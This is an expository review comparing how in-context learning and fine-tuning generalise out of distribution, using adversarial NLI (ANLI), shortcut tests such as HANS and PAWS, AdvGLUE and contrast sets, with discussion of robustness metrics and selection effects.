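# Out-of-distribution generalisation of in-context learning and fine-tuning on adversarial inference and compositional benchmarks

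## Two ways to teach a model a task, and how their generalisation is measured

A large language model is a neural network first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. In this stage, called pretraining, the network learns to predict missing text by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in a corpus of about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and trained Google's model of the same name to recover them. OpenAI's GPT models predict the next word from the words before it. Neither kind of pretraining is aimed at a particular task, so someone has to teach the model the task later.

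The two main ways to teach a model a task are fine-tuning and in-context learning (ICL). Fine-tuning continues training the model on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights. ICL puts the examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and leaves the weights unchanged. Either method can work well on test items that resemble the examples, but researchers disagree about what happens on items that do not.

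The case for expecting fine-tuning and in-context learning to generalise differently goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They argued that a large, flexible model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can easily learn shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label in that dataset but not elsewhere. They suggested that a prompt with a few dozen examples leaves less room for this. This was a conjecture at the time, because they did not fine-tune GPT-3 and so had no direct comparison.

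### One inference item, taught twice

Much of the later evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Two corpora are the standard training sets. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method on ten genres of American English, from telephone calls to travel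 guides, to build the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Since each worker wrote one hypothesis per label, the labels are about equally common, and random guessing is right about a third of the time.

Here is a pair from SNLI. The premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing." The hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport." All five annotators marked it as entailment. The instructions that Bowman and colleagues gave their workers happen to contain three examples to teach with, all about the same two dogs. In the format that Brown and colleagues used to put inference items to GPT-3, the whole prompt looks like this:

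> Two dogs are running through a field. Question: There are animals outdoors. True, False, or Neither? **True**
>
> Two dogs are running through a field. Question: Some puppies are running to catch a stick. True, False, or Neither? **Neither**
>
> Two dogs are running through a field. Question: The pets are sitting on a couch. True, False, or Neither? **False**
>
> A soccer game with multiple males playing. Question: Some men are playing a sport. True, False, or Neither?

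The first three items are demonstrations, which are worked examples with their answers. Given the prompt, the model produces a probability for every word that could come next. The experimenter compares only the probabilities of the permitted answers and takes the most likely one, which is how Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) score their prompted models in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. The model's weights don't change, so the prompt has no effect once it is removed. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or only recognises one seen in pretraining.

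Fine-tuning can use the same three dog examples. The model receives each one separately, without the answer. The loss measures the model's error and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. If it gives "True", the right answer to the first example, a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough passes over the examples, the probability might reach 0.9 and the loss 0.11. (These probabilities are made up. Mosbach and colleagues made 40 passes with a learning rate, the factor that scales the adjustments, of 0.00001.) At test time, the model receives only the soccer pair, and anything it learned from the dog examples is stored in its weights.

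In symbols, let Φ stand for the pretrained weights, d₁ to dₖ for the examples, x for the test item and y for an answer. The two methods compute different probabilities:

- ICL: P(y | d₁, …, dₖ, x), with weights Φ
- fine-tuning: P(y | x), with weights Φ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the change that training on d₁ to dₖ produced

Fine-tuning comes in several versions. Devlin and colleagues add a new classifier head, a small untrained layer with one output per label, and update it along with all the old weights. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) describes pattern-based fine-tuning, which rewrites each item as text with a gap, such as "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie", and trains the model to fill the gap with the right answer word, without adding a layer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes low-rank adaptation,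 which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The model then uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀.

The dog example above was pattern-based. A new head starts from random numbers, so it can't use what the model already knows about the words "true" and "false". LoRA mostly serves to reduce the number of trainable weights. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 correction has 8,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in full fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues tried all three on a small inference dataset with 16 examples. Patterns did better overall than a new head, and they did about as well with LoRA as with every weight trained.

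The two methods can also be combined. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studies in-context fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights using prompts that contain labelled examples. Models trained with random examples gain little from helpful examples later, while models trained with close matches do worse when no close match is available and tend to copy labels from the prompt.

In nearly every comparison, the model's context window limits how many examples a prompt can hold. OPT, the family of open models that Mosbach and colleagues used, has a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too small for 32 examples from their small inference dataset. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so it can use all 392,702 pairs in the MNLI training set. An experiment that compares prompting with 16 demonstrations to fine-tuning on all of MNLI therefore tests the effect of the amount of data as much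 as the effect of the method.

### Out of distribution relative to what?

A test is in distribution if its items come from the same distribution as some reference set, and out of distribution (OOD) if they do not. MNLI includes a mild OOD test. Its training set covers only five of its ten genres, and its test items are split evenly between those five ("matched") and the other five ("mismatched"). Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong network at the time, on MNLI and got 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half, so the unfamiliar genres barely lowered its accuracy. On the photo captions of SNLI, a different corpus with the same task and labels, the same network scored 60.7%, almost twelve points lower. ESIM reached 86.7% on SNLI when trained on it, so the captions were not harder in themselves.

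Later tests are harder by design. Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for instance, consists of items that people wrote to fool particular models. Other tests measure compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (Hosseini, Vani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that someone who understands "green plate", "black plate" and "green vase" will understand "black vase" without having come across one. Experimenters usually test this ability with semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression such as a database query.

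In all these cases the reference set is the adaptation data, the examples that teach the task, whether they appear in a prompt or are used to update the weights. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, for example, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) adapt models with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and count 15 other question-answering datasets as out of distribution. The definition does not depend on the pretraining data.

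The alternative is to use the pretraining data as the reference set, which changes what counts as out of distribution. The soccer pair has been free to download since 2015, so a recent model may well have seen that exact pair in pretraining. "Black vase" is an ordinary English phrase, and a combination like this can be common on the web even if it is missing from the adaptation data.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) formalises this second meaning. Pretraining tasks come from a distribution π and test tasks from another, ρ. The error on test tasks is at most the error on pretraining tasks multiplied by the maximum of the ratio ρ/π. If some kind of task is fifty times as common at test time as in pretraining, the bound is at least fifty times the pretraining error. If it never occurred in pretraining, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.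 A pretraining distribution with heavier tails, which gives unusual tasks more weight, improves performance on OOD tasks but worsens it on ordinary ones.

Nobody can compute that ratio for a model whose pretraining data is a large part of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true OOD datasets are hard to define for such models, and instead trains a small model from scratch on clean, machine-written children's stories, spelled out letter by letter, so that typos are certain, or nearly certain, to be new to it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with natural-language benchmarks in general, using MNLI as their example. They argue that its boundary between in and out of distribution is vague, and that it is open to contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of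 them in the pretraining data. They therefore test on languages they invented.

The dispute over whether ICL generalises better than fine-tuning depends on whether generalisation is measured against the adaptation data or the pretraining data. Suppose a prompted model keeps its accuracy on a test where a fine-tuned model's accuracy collapses. ICL generalised better relative to the adaptation data. But the pretraining data may already have included similar material, in which case the prompted model only kept what it had learned, while fine-tuning damaged it. The same scores fit both explanations. Testing on inputs that neither dataset covers could help distinguish them, because only the first explanation gives a reason to expect the prompted model to stay ahead there.

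### Gaps and trends

ID is a model's accuracy on test items from the same distribution as the adaptation data, and OOD is its accuracy on test items from a shifted distribution.

- absolute gap = ID − OOD
- relative gap = (ID − OOD) / ID
- effective robustness = OOD − β(ID)

In the last formula, β(ID) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with that ID accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) bases this measure on tests of 204 image classifiers. It plots each model's accuracy on shifted data against its standard accuracy, and on several of the tests the ordinary models fall close to a single line. The line gives β, and a model's effective robustness is its height above the line. Awadalla and colleagues apply the measure to language models and fit the line to fully fine-tuned models. Those models therefore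 have an effective robustness of about zero on average, by construction, and a prompted model's effective robustness is how far its OOD accuracy exceeds that expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same ID accuracy.

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Three models take a test with two possible answers, and the trend among fine-tuned models is OOD = 0.8 × ID − 10.

| Model | ID | OOD | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
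|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% | 62 | −2 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 5 | 7% | 50 | +20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 30 | +20 |

Model A loses 30 points, but the trend predicts a loss of 28 for a model with its ID accuracy, so A is only 2 points below the trend. Model B is 20 points above the trend, which is the pattern people have in mind when they call ICL more robust. Model C has no gap because it is guessing. Its 20 points of effective robustness are also meaningless, because at an ID accuracy of 50 the trend line predicts an OOD accuracy of 30, which is below chance, and the line should not be extended that far down.

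Reporting OOD accuracy alongside any gap avoids the problem with C, and Hosseini and colleagues plot the two against each other. It also helps when a model with a smaller gap is less accurate on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The first is more robust in their sense, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, so it is the better choice for anyone who only needs correct answers there.

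A gap can also arise simply because the test is harder. Hosseini and colleagues address this by taking demonstrations from each half of a dataset and testing on both halves. ID is the average of the two runs in which demonstrations and test items come from the same half, and OOD is the average of the two in which they come from different halves. If one half is harder, it lowers both averages, so its effect on the difference largely cancels. Most of the benchmarks lack this symmetry because their makers built the shifted set to be difficult.

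The straight line in the table is a simplification too. Published studies usually fit the trend on logit-scaled axes, replacing each accuracy p, written as a fraction, with ln(p / (1 − p)). *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives this function for its own fit. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 95% becomes 2.94. On this scale, the step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is nearly four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. Researchers then convert the fitted curve back into percentages before the subtraction. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares the scales on two image test sets and finds that the share of variation the line accounts for rises from 0.98 on plain axes to 1.0 on logit or the very similar probit axes.

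Shortcut tests may be less well-behaved than those cases. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that when a dataset contains spurious correlations, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy stays curved even on probit axes. Adversarial selection can also make the relation nonlinear. Taori and colleagues include ImageNet-A, a set of photos selected because one standard classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and stronger models improved steeply, so the trend bends sharply instead of following a straight line. NLI has tests of both kinds, and on either kind a model can score well above a straight line only because the true trend bends at that point.

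## Adversarial NLI: examples written to fool BERT and RoBERTa

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by paying crowdworkers to write inference items that a fine-tuned model would get wrong. They then trained a stronger model on the results and had the workers write items to fool that one too. Models fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI do very badly on ANLI, while the best prompted models now do well. Because the test consists of items on which BERT and RoBERTa fail, this gap is weaker evidence than it seems that ICL generalises better.

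### How the writers worked

A writer receives a target label and a context, a passage of several sentences that serves as the premise. The writer writes a hypothesis to fit the label, the model immediately classifies the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gave each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the writer notes a possible reason and the item goes to two other people. Nie and colleagues keep the item if both confirm the writer's label. If only one does, a third person breaks the tie.

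In one item from the second round, the context is a Wikipedia passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat and contrasts them with ranged weapons, which work at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

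The process ran for three rounds, each with a new target model. RoBERTa is a stronger version of BERT with more pretraining. FEVER is a dataset of factual claims paired with evidence.

| Round | Model under attack | Its NLI training data | Contexts | Test items | Hypotheses that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 8.1% |
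| 3 | RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The last column counts only errors that the verifiers confirmed. ANLI's training sets, 162,865 items in all, also include hypotheses that the model classified correctly, but the test sets contain only confirmed errors. The labels are balanced here too, so chance accuracy is 33%.

### Fine-tuned models

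Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a pretrained model with a different design) in various ways, then tested them. The figures are percentages of test items.

| Model | NLI training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
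| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all of ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all of ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

BERT scores zero on round 1 because that exact model was the target, and the test set contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa, after the same training, scores 92.6% on SNLI and 90.8% on the matched half of MNLI, but almost 69 points lower on round 3. Adding FEVER and ANLI's own training data raises its ANLI scores by 22 to 26 points.

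On rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa trained on ANLI does little better than a model that never sees the premise. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa on the same data with the premises removed, and it scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 on rounds 1, 2 and 3. The model trained with premises scored 24 points higher on round 1, but less than 3 points higher on round 2 and less than 2 points higher on round 3. Nie and colleagues attributed the low scores to very hard test items rather than poor training data, because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone reaches 86% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI.

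### Prompted models

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ANLI in 2020. Their smaller models scored almost exactly at chance on every round, even with demonstrations. The full model made visible progress only on round 3, where it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result of the time. If that result was XLNet's 48.3%, the halfway point is 40.8%, so GPT-3 scored about 40%. In 2022, Smith, Patwary and colleagues tested a Microsoft and NVIDIA model with three times as many weights as GPT-3, but only on round 2 (*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*).

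Recent scores are far higher. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave two sizes of OLMo 3, an open model, five demonstrations before each item. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models on round 3 and got the best result from Google's Gemma 3 27B with 24 demonstrations.

| Prompted model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Beats RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI? | Beats RoBERTa trained on ANLI too? |
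|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | – | 34.0 | about 40 | yes | no |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | – | 39.6 | – | yes | no |
| OLMo 3 7B (2026) | 66.2 | 50.9 | 50.2 | yes | on rounds 2 and 3 |
| OLMo 3 32B (2026) | 75.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B (2026) | – | – | 66.8 | yes | yes |

The scores are not perfectly comparable. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for a model's general preference for one label by subtracting each answer's average score over the whole test. With no demonstrations, this raises OLMo 3 32B's average over the three rounds from 61.6% to 64.0%. Perez and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each label, and pick the best of several prompt configurations after the fact. Neither choice could account for a lead of 16 points or more over RoBERTa on round 3. But OLMo 3 32B leads ANLI-trained RoBERTa by only 1.2 points on round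 1, and OLMo 3 7B leads it by only 2.0 points on round 2. With 1,000 items, either difference could be due to chance.

These results do not compare in-context learning and fine-tuning in the same model. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and has a few hundred million weights, about a hundredth as many as OLMo 3 32B, and neither 2026 study fine-tuned its large models on ANLI.

The demonstrations also improve scores only a little. OLMo 3 32B scores 74.0, 61.1 and 56.8 on the three rounds with only an instruction, and the five examples add 1.0, 3.3 and 4.0 points. Gemma 3 27B gains 6.8 points, the most of the six models that Perez and colleagues tried. On round 2, GPT-3 does slightly worse with a full set of demonstrations than with none (34.0 against 35.4). Megatron-Turing NLG rises from 36.6 to 39.7 with one demonstration and gains nothing from more. Smith and colleagues suggest that the first demonstration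 shows the model the answer format, while the others are about unrelated subjects and add no knowledge.

So most of the improvement since GPT-3 must come from the newer models themselves, and some of it may be due to contamination. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o averages 71.4% over the three rounds in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%, and Grok 4.7 77.9%, all well above the 56.1% that ANLI-trained RoBERTa averaged when they reran it. Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers and was tested on only 400 items per task. Other recent models, such as Muse Glimmer 30B (55.6%) and OLMo 3 7B (51.4%), score below RoBERTa before any correction for label preference.

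These scores depend on the content of the sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the items and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. Models that answer directly kept 36–72% of it on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. ANLI-trained RoBERTa kept 24%, similar to the prompted models. Grok 4.7 was the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

### Demonstrations that match the test, and demonstrations that don't

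The demonstrations in all these few-shot experiments come from ANLI's own training data. The test is therefore in-distribution relative to the adaptation data, and the prompted models should be compared with models trained on ANLI. For RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI, ANLI is out-of-distribution. The equivalent ICL experiment would prompt a model with MNLI examples and test it on ANLI, but none of the four studies tried that.

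Smith and colleagues did vary the match between demonstrations and test items on another dataset, HANS, which consists of sentence pairs made from templates to expose shortcuts such as word overlap. HANS covers 30 grammatical constructions and has two labels, so chance is 50%. For the main results, no demonstration used the same construction as the test item. Megatron-Turing NLG scored 51.6% with no demonstrations, 60.0% with one and 73.2% in the few-shot setting. GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, stayed around chance throughout.

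That is a real gain on constructions the prompt did not show, but part of it has little to do with inference. Without demonstrations, the model put an average of only 70% of its probability on the two permitted answers and strongly preferred one of them. Two demonstrations fixed the first problem and reduced the preference. Taking both demonstrations from the entailment class raised accuracy further, from 70.2% to 73%, and using more demonstrations and a shifted decision threshold raised it to 78.6%.

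Smith and colleagues then allowed demonstrations with the same construction as the test item. Adding more of these raised accuracy substantially, whereas adding demonstrations of other constructions tended to lower it. They concluded that the examples in a prompt, much like fine-tuning data, have to match the test distribution for the best results, and that ICL does not automatically solve overfitting to a narrow dataset. This goes against the hope Brown and colleagues had expressed for few-shot prompting.

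### Difficulty is relative to the model under attack

After training on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa scores 22.1% on round 3, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Writers kept trying until a RoBERTa model made a mistake, and the test set includes only those mistakes, so it is full of examples on which RoBERTa is confidently wrong. A random guesser doesn't share RoBERTa's tendency towards these errors, so it scores higher without understanding more.

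The effect is most extreme in Round 1, because BERT is wrong on every item. A program that ran BERT, discarded its answer and picked at random between the other two labels would score 50% on average, more than RoBERTa's 47.6%.

The targets of rounds 2 and 3 don't score exactly zero because there were several of them. Nie and colleagues trained a set of RoBERTa models with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so an item had to fool only one. But the models share many of their errors. Suppose a model repeats the attacked model's mistake on 40% of the items and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is 0.6 × 33.3, or 20%. (The 40% is made up, but the actual score of the round 3 targets is 20.4%.)

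On round 3, GPT-3 scores about 40%, 18 points above RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI. Random guessing would beat RoBERTa by 11 points, so only about 7 points of GPT-3's lead come from performing better than chance. On round 2, GPT-3 scores 34.0%, which is indistinguishable from chance but still almost 9 points above RoBERTa. OLMo 3 32B scores 60.8% on round 3, 27 points above chance, which is a substantial result regardless of RoBERTa's handicap on examples written to fool it.

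The handicap can even reverse the ranking of two fine-tuned models. Of the versions trained on rounds 1 and 2, RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on matched MNLI (91.0% against 86.3%) but lower on round 3, which targeted that RoBERTa (20.4% against 33.4%). Training on round 3 closes most of the gap, but RoBERTa still scores 44.4% against 46.1% for a BERT trained on SNLI, MNLI and all three rounds. The handicap also makes effective robustness meaningless here. A trend line through BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on SNLI and MNLI, would slope downwards, so a higher MNLI score would predict a lower round 3 score.

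Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, measured the average probability that each target gave to the correct label. These are their figures for items that require plausibility judgments or outside facts:

| Model | Round 1 items | Round 2 items | Round 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 target (BERT) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Round 2 target (RoBERTa) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
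| Round 3 target (RoBERTa) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Each target model does worst on the round of examples written to fool it. This holds for every type of inference considered, so the low scores don't come from one weakness, such as arithmetic, that the example writers happened to find.

Training data seems to matter as well as model family. BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI scores below chance on rounds 2 and 3, even though the writers were targeting RoBERTa by then. Both models were trained on those two datasets. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tests a less similar model, which has 0.8 billion weights and receives each sentence pair as a graph. It was at chance on ANLI before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on SNLI, it scored below chance on round 1 (28.5%) and at chance on rounds 2 and 3 (33.0% and 32.8%). SNLI may have taught it some of the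 same habits it taught BERT. A second phase of training, on ANLI, raised its scores on the three rounds to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%.

ANLI was also hard for models it was not written to fool. With demonstrations, GPT-3 matched a fine-tuned BERT on RTE, an older inference test, but it scored barely above chance on ANLI. The items were hard for all models in 2020, and harder still for the ones the writers were targeting.

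### What the items require, and how good the labels are

Williams, Thrush and Kiela had a linguist mark the kinds of inference behind the label of each of the 3,200 development items, which come from the same process as the test items. An item can have several. The most common kind is reasoning from plausibility or outside facts, which 58% of items need in round 1 and 64% in round 3. One such item gives a news report of a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, with the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary." The label is entailment, which depends on knowing that lampposts don't move. Other items require understanding wordplay or what a speaker implies, or working out who or what a phrase refers to. Working out references was the hardest category for the models overall.

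The share of numerical items falls from 41% in round 1 to 20% in round 3. Williams, Thrush and Kiela suggest that training on earlier rounds made the target models better with numbers, so writers had to find other ways to fool them. But the change of sources probably explains much of the later drop, since only round 3 includes fiction, and numbers matter in 3.5% of the items with fiction contexts, compared with 40% of those with Wikipedia contexts. The basic category, which includes negation, comparisons and word meanings, grows from 31% to 50% over the same rounds.

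Some apparent model errors are really labelling errors, because a model that is right will disagree with a writer whose label is wrong. In round 1 the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of hypotheses, but verifiers confirmed model errors on only 18.3% of all hypotheses. In the later rounds they confirmed about half of the apparent errors. The remaining examples are labelled about as reliably as ordinary NLI data. Verifiers agreed with the writer's label 84–86% of the time, compared with 86% for SNLI and 85% for MNLI. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is between 0.67 and 0.74 on the three test sets and 0.70 on SNLI.

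The linguist disagreed with 2–3% of the labels and found about another 3% of items ambiguous. These items are too few to explain scores in the 40s, but they rule out a perfect score. A few labels are also out of date. One context describes a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The label is entailment because the writer was working in 2019. A model that correctly uses 2026 as the current year will be marked wrong.

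### What a fair adversarial comparison would need

Nie and colleagues point out that their procedure works against any classifier and suggest putting more varied models in the loop. The natural way to compare ICL with fine-tuning would be to attack two versions of one pretrained model, one fine-tuned on MNLI and the other prompted with MNLI demonstrations. The same writers would attack both versions without knowing which they faced, using the same passages, target labels and limit on attempts.

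This would produce two sets of confirmed errors, and each version should be tested on the other's set. If the fine-tuned version scored 55% on items the prompted one got wrong, and the prompted version scored 45% on items the fine-tuned one got wrong, fine-tuning would come out ahead, regardless of how each version scored on its own errors. Hosseini and colleagues' design uses the same two-way comparison. ANLI allows the comparison in only one direction, because all its target models were fine-tuned.

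A second measure, which needs no test set, is the share of hypotheses that fool each version of the model. Nie and colleagues use this rate to track their own models. On Wikipedia contexts, it fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3. Because the rate also counts failed attempts, it avoids the selection effect, provided that the writers and passages are equally good for both versions.

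Prompting adds a difficulty because the result depends on the choice of demonstrations. If the demonstrations stay fixed, writers may learn to exploit that particular prompt. Drawing new ones for every attempt would guard against this, much as switching among several RoBERTa models did in ANLI.

Writing new items without trying to fool a model would remove the bias, but probably also the difficulty. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 148 items from text newer than September 2026, with instructions that ruled out the best-known shortcuts. All eight large models they tested scored between 93% and 98%, which leaves little room for one method to beat another.

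## GPT-3 prompts against fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on shortcut tests

The makers of a test can avoid ANLI's selection effect by picking a shortcut in advance and writing items on which it gives the wrong answer, without checking the items against a particular model. HANS and PAWS do this for word overlap, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning gets many of their items wrong. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compares a prompted GPT-3 model with much smaller fine-tuned models on both of these and several other tests. GPT-3 lost less accuracy on every test. But the models also differed in size, pretraining and number of examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompting and fine-tuning as methods.

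### The word-overlap shortcut

One HANS item has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI would answer "entailment" anyway. Among MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labelled entailment and only 261 are not. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can use negation as a second shortcut for those pairs and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

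HANS has 1,000 pairs from each of its 30 templates, half of which produce entailed hypotheses. Contradiction and neutral both count as "non-entailment".

After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base scored 84% on MNLI but answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. Averaged over the templates, it was right on 98% of the entailed pairs and 12% of the non-entailed pairs. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the grammar, because the same pretrained model does well on subject-verb agreement. They mostly blame MNLI, which gives a model little reason to use that grammar for inference. When they added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. It also handled some, but not all, of the templates they held out of training.

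Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS and linguists scored 97%. Unlike BERT, the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

PAWS tests the same shortcut in paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but are not paraphrases. Such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a standard training set of about 400,000 question pairs. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built PAWS with a program that swaps words within a sentence, and kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on its label. They also machine-translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back to produce true paraphrases. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training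 data raised its PAWS score to 85.0% and left its QQP score unchanged.

In both cases, fine-tuning on suitable data largely removed the failure. The test was then in distribution relative to that data, so the improvement is not evidence of OOD generalisation, but it does show that the original training sets caused much of the problem.

### Attacked sentences and contrast sets

AdvGLUE alters ordinary test items without changing the correct answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Some attacks introduce typos ("fo01ish" for "foolish") or synonyms, while others rephrase the sentence or add an irrelevant web link. Human reviewers removed about 90% of the automatically generated items because they changed the meaning or misled readers. The benchmark also includes human-written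 items, 193 of them from ANLI.

The automatic attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa models, and Wang and colleagues kept only the items that fooled all of them. AdvGLUE therefore puts RoBERTa at the same kind of disadvantage as ANLI does.

To build a contrast set, experts on a dataset make small edits to its test items that change the correct answer. In one example from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), a film review complains that a promising premise comes to nothing. The edited version calls the premise perfect and says the film connects deeply with its audience, so the label changes from negative to positive. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process to avoid collecting the failures of one model.

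### What Si and colleagues found

Si and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with 16 random demonstrations from each task's original training data and none from the shifted tests. Their "GPT-3" is mainly code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI Codex model whose size is not public. They compared it with models fine-tuned on the original training data. The figures below are accuracies on the original test, then on the shifted one.

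| Shift | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI to HANS | RoBERTa | 89.1 → 77.1 | 77.6 → 75.3 |
| QQP to PAWS | RoBERTa | 89.0 → 39.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 |
| GLUE to AdvGLUE | RoBERTa | 91.7 → 51.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) to its contrast set | RoBERTa | 86.1 → 71.1 | 85.5 → 80.0 |
| IMDb (film reviews) to its contrast set | BERT | 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.1 → 93.6 |

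GPT-3's accuracy falls by 2.3 points from MNLI to HANS, while RoBERTa's falls by 12.0. GPT-3's drop is smaller because it starts from a much lower MNLI score, and RoBERTa is still 1.8 points more accurate on HANS. Si and colleagues' general statement that GPT-3 is more accurate on the OOD tests therefore does not hold for HANS.

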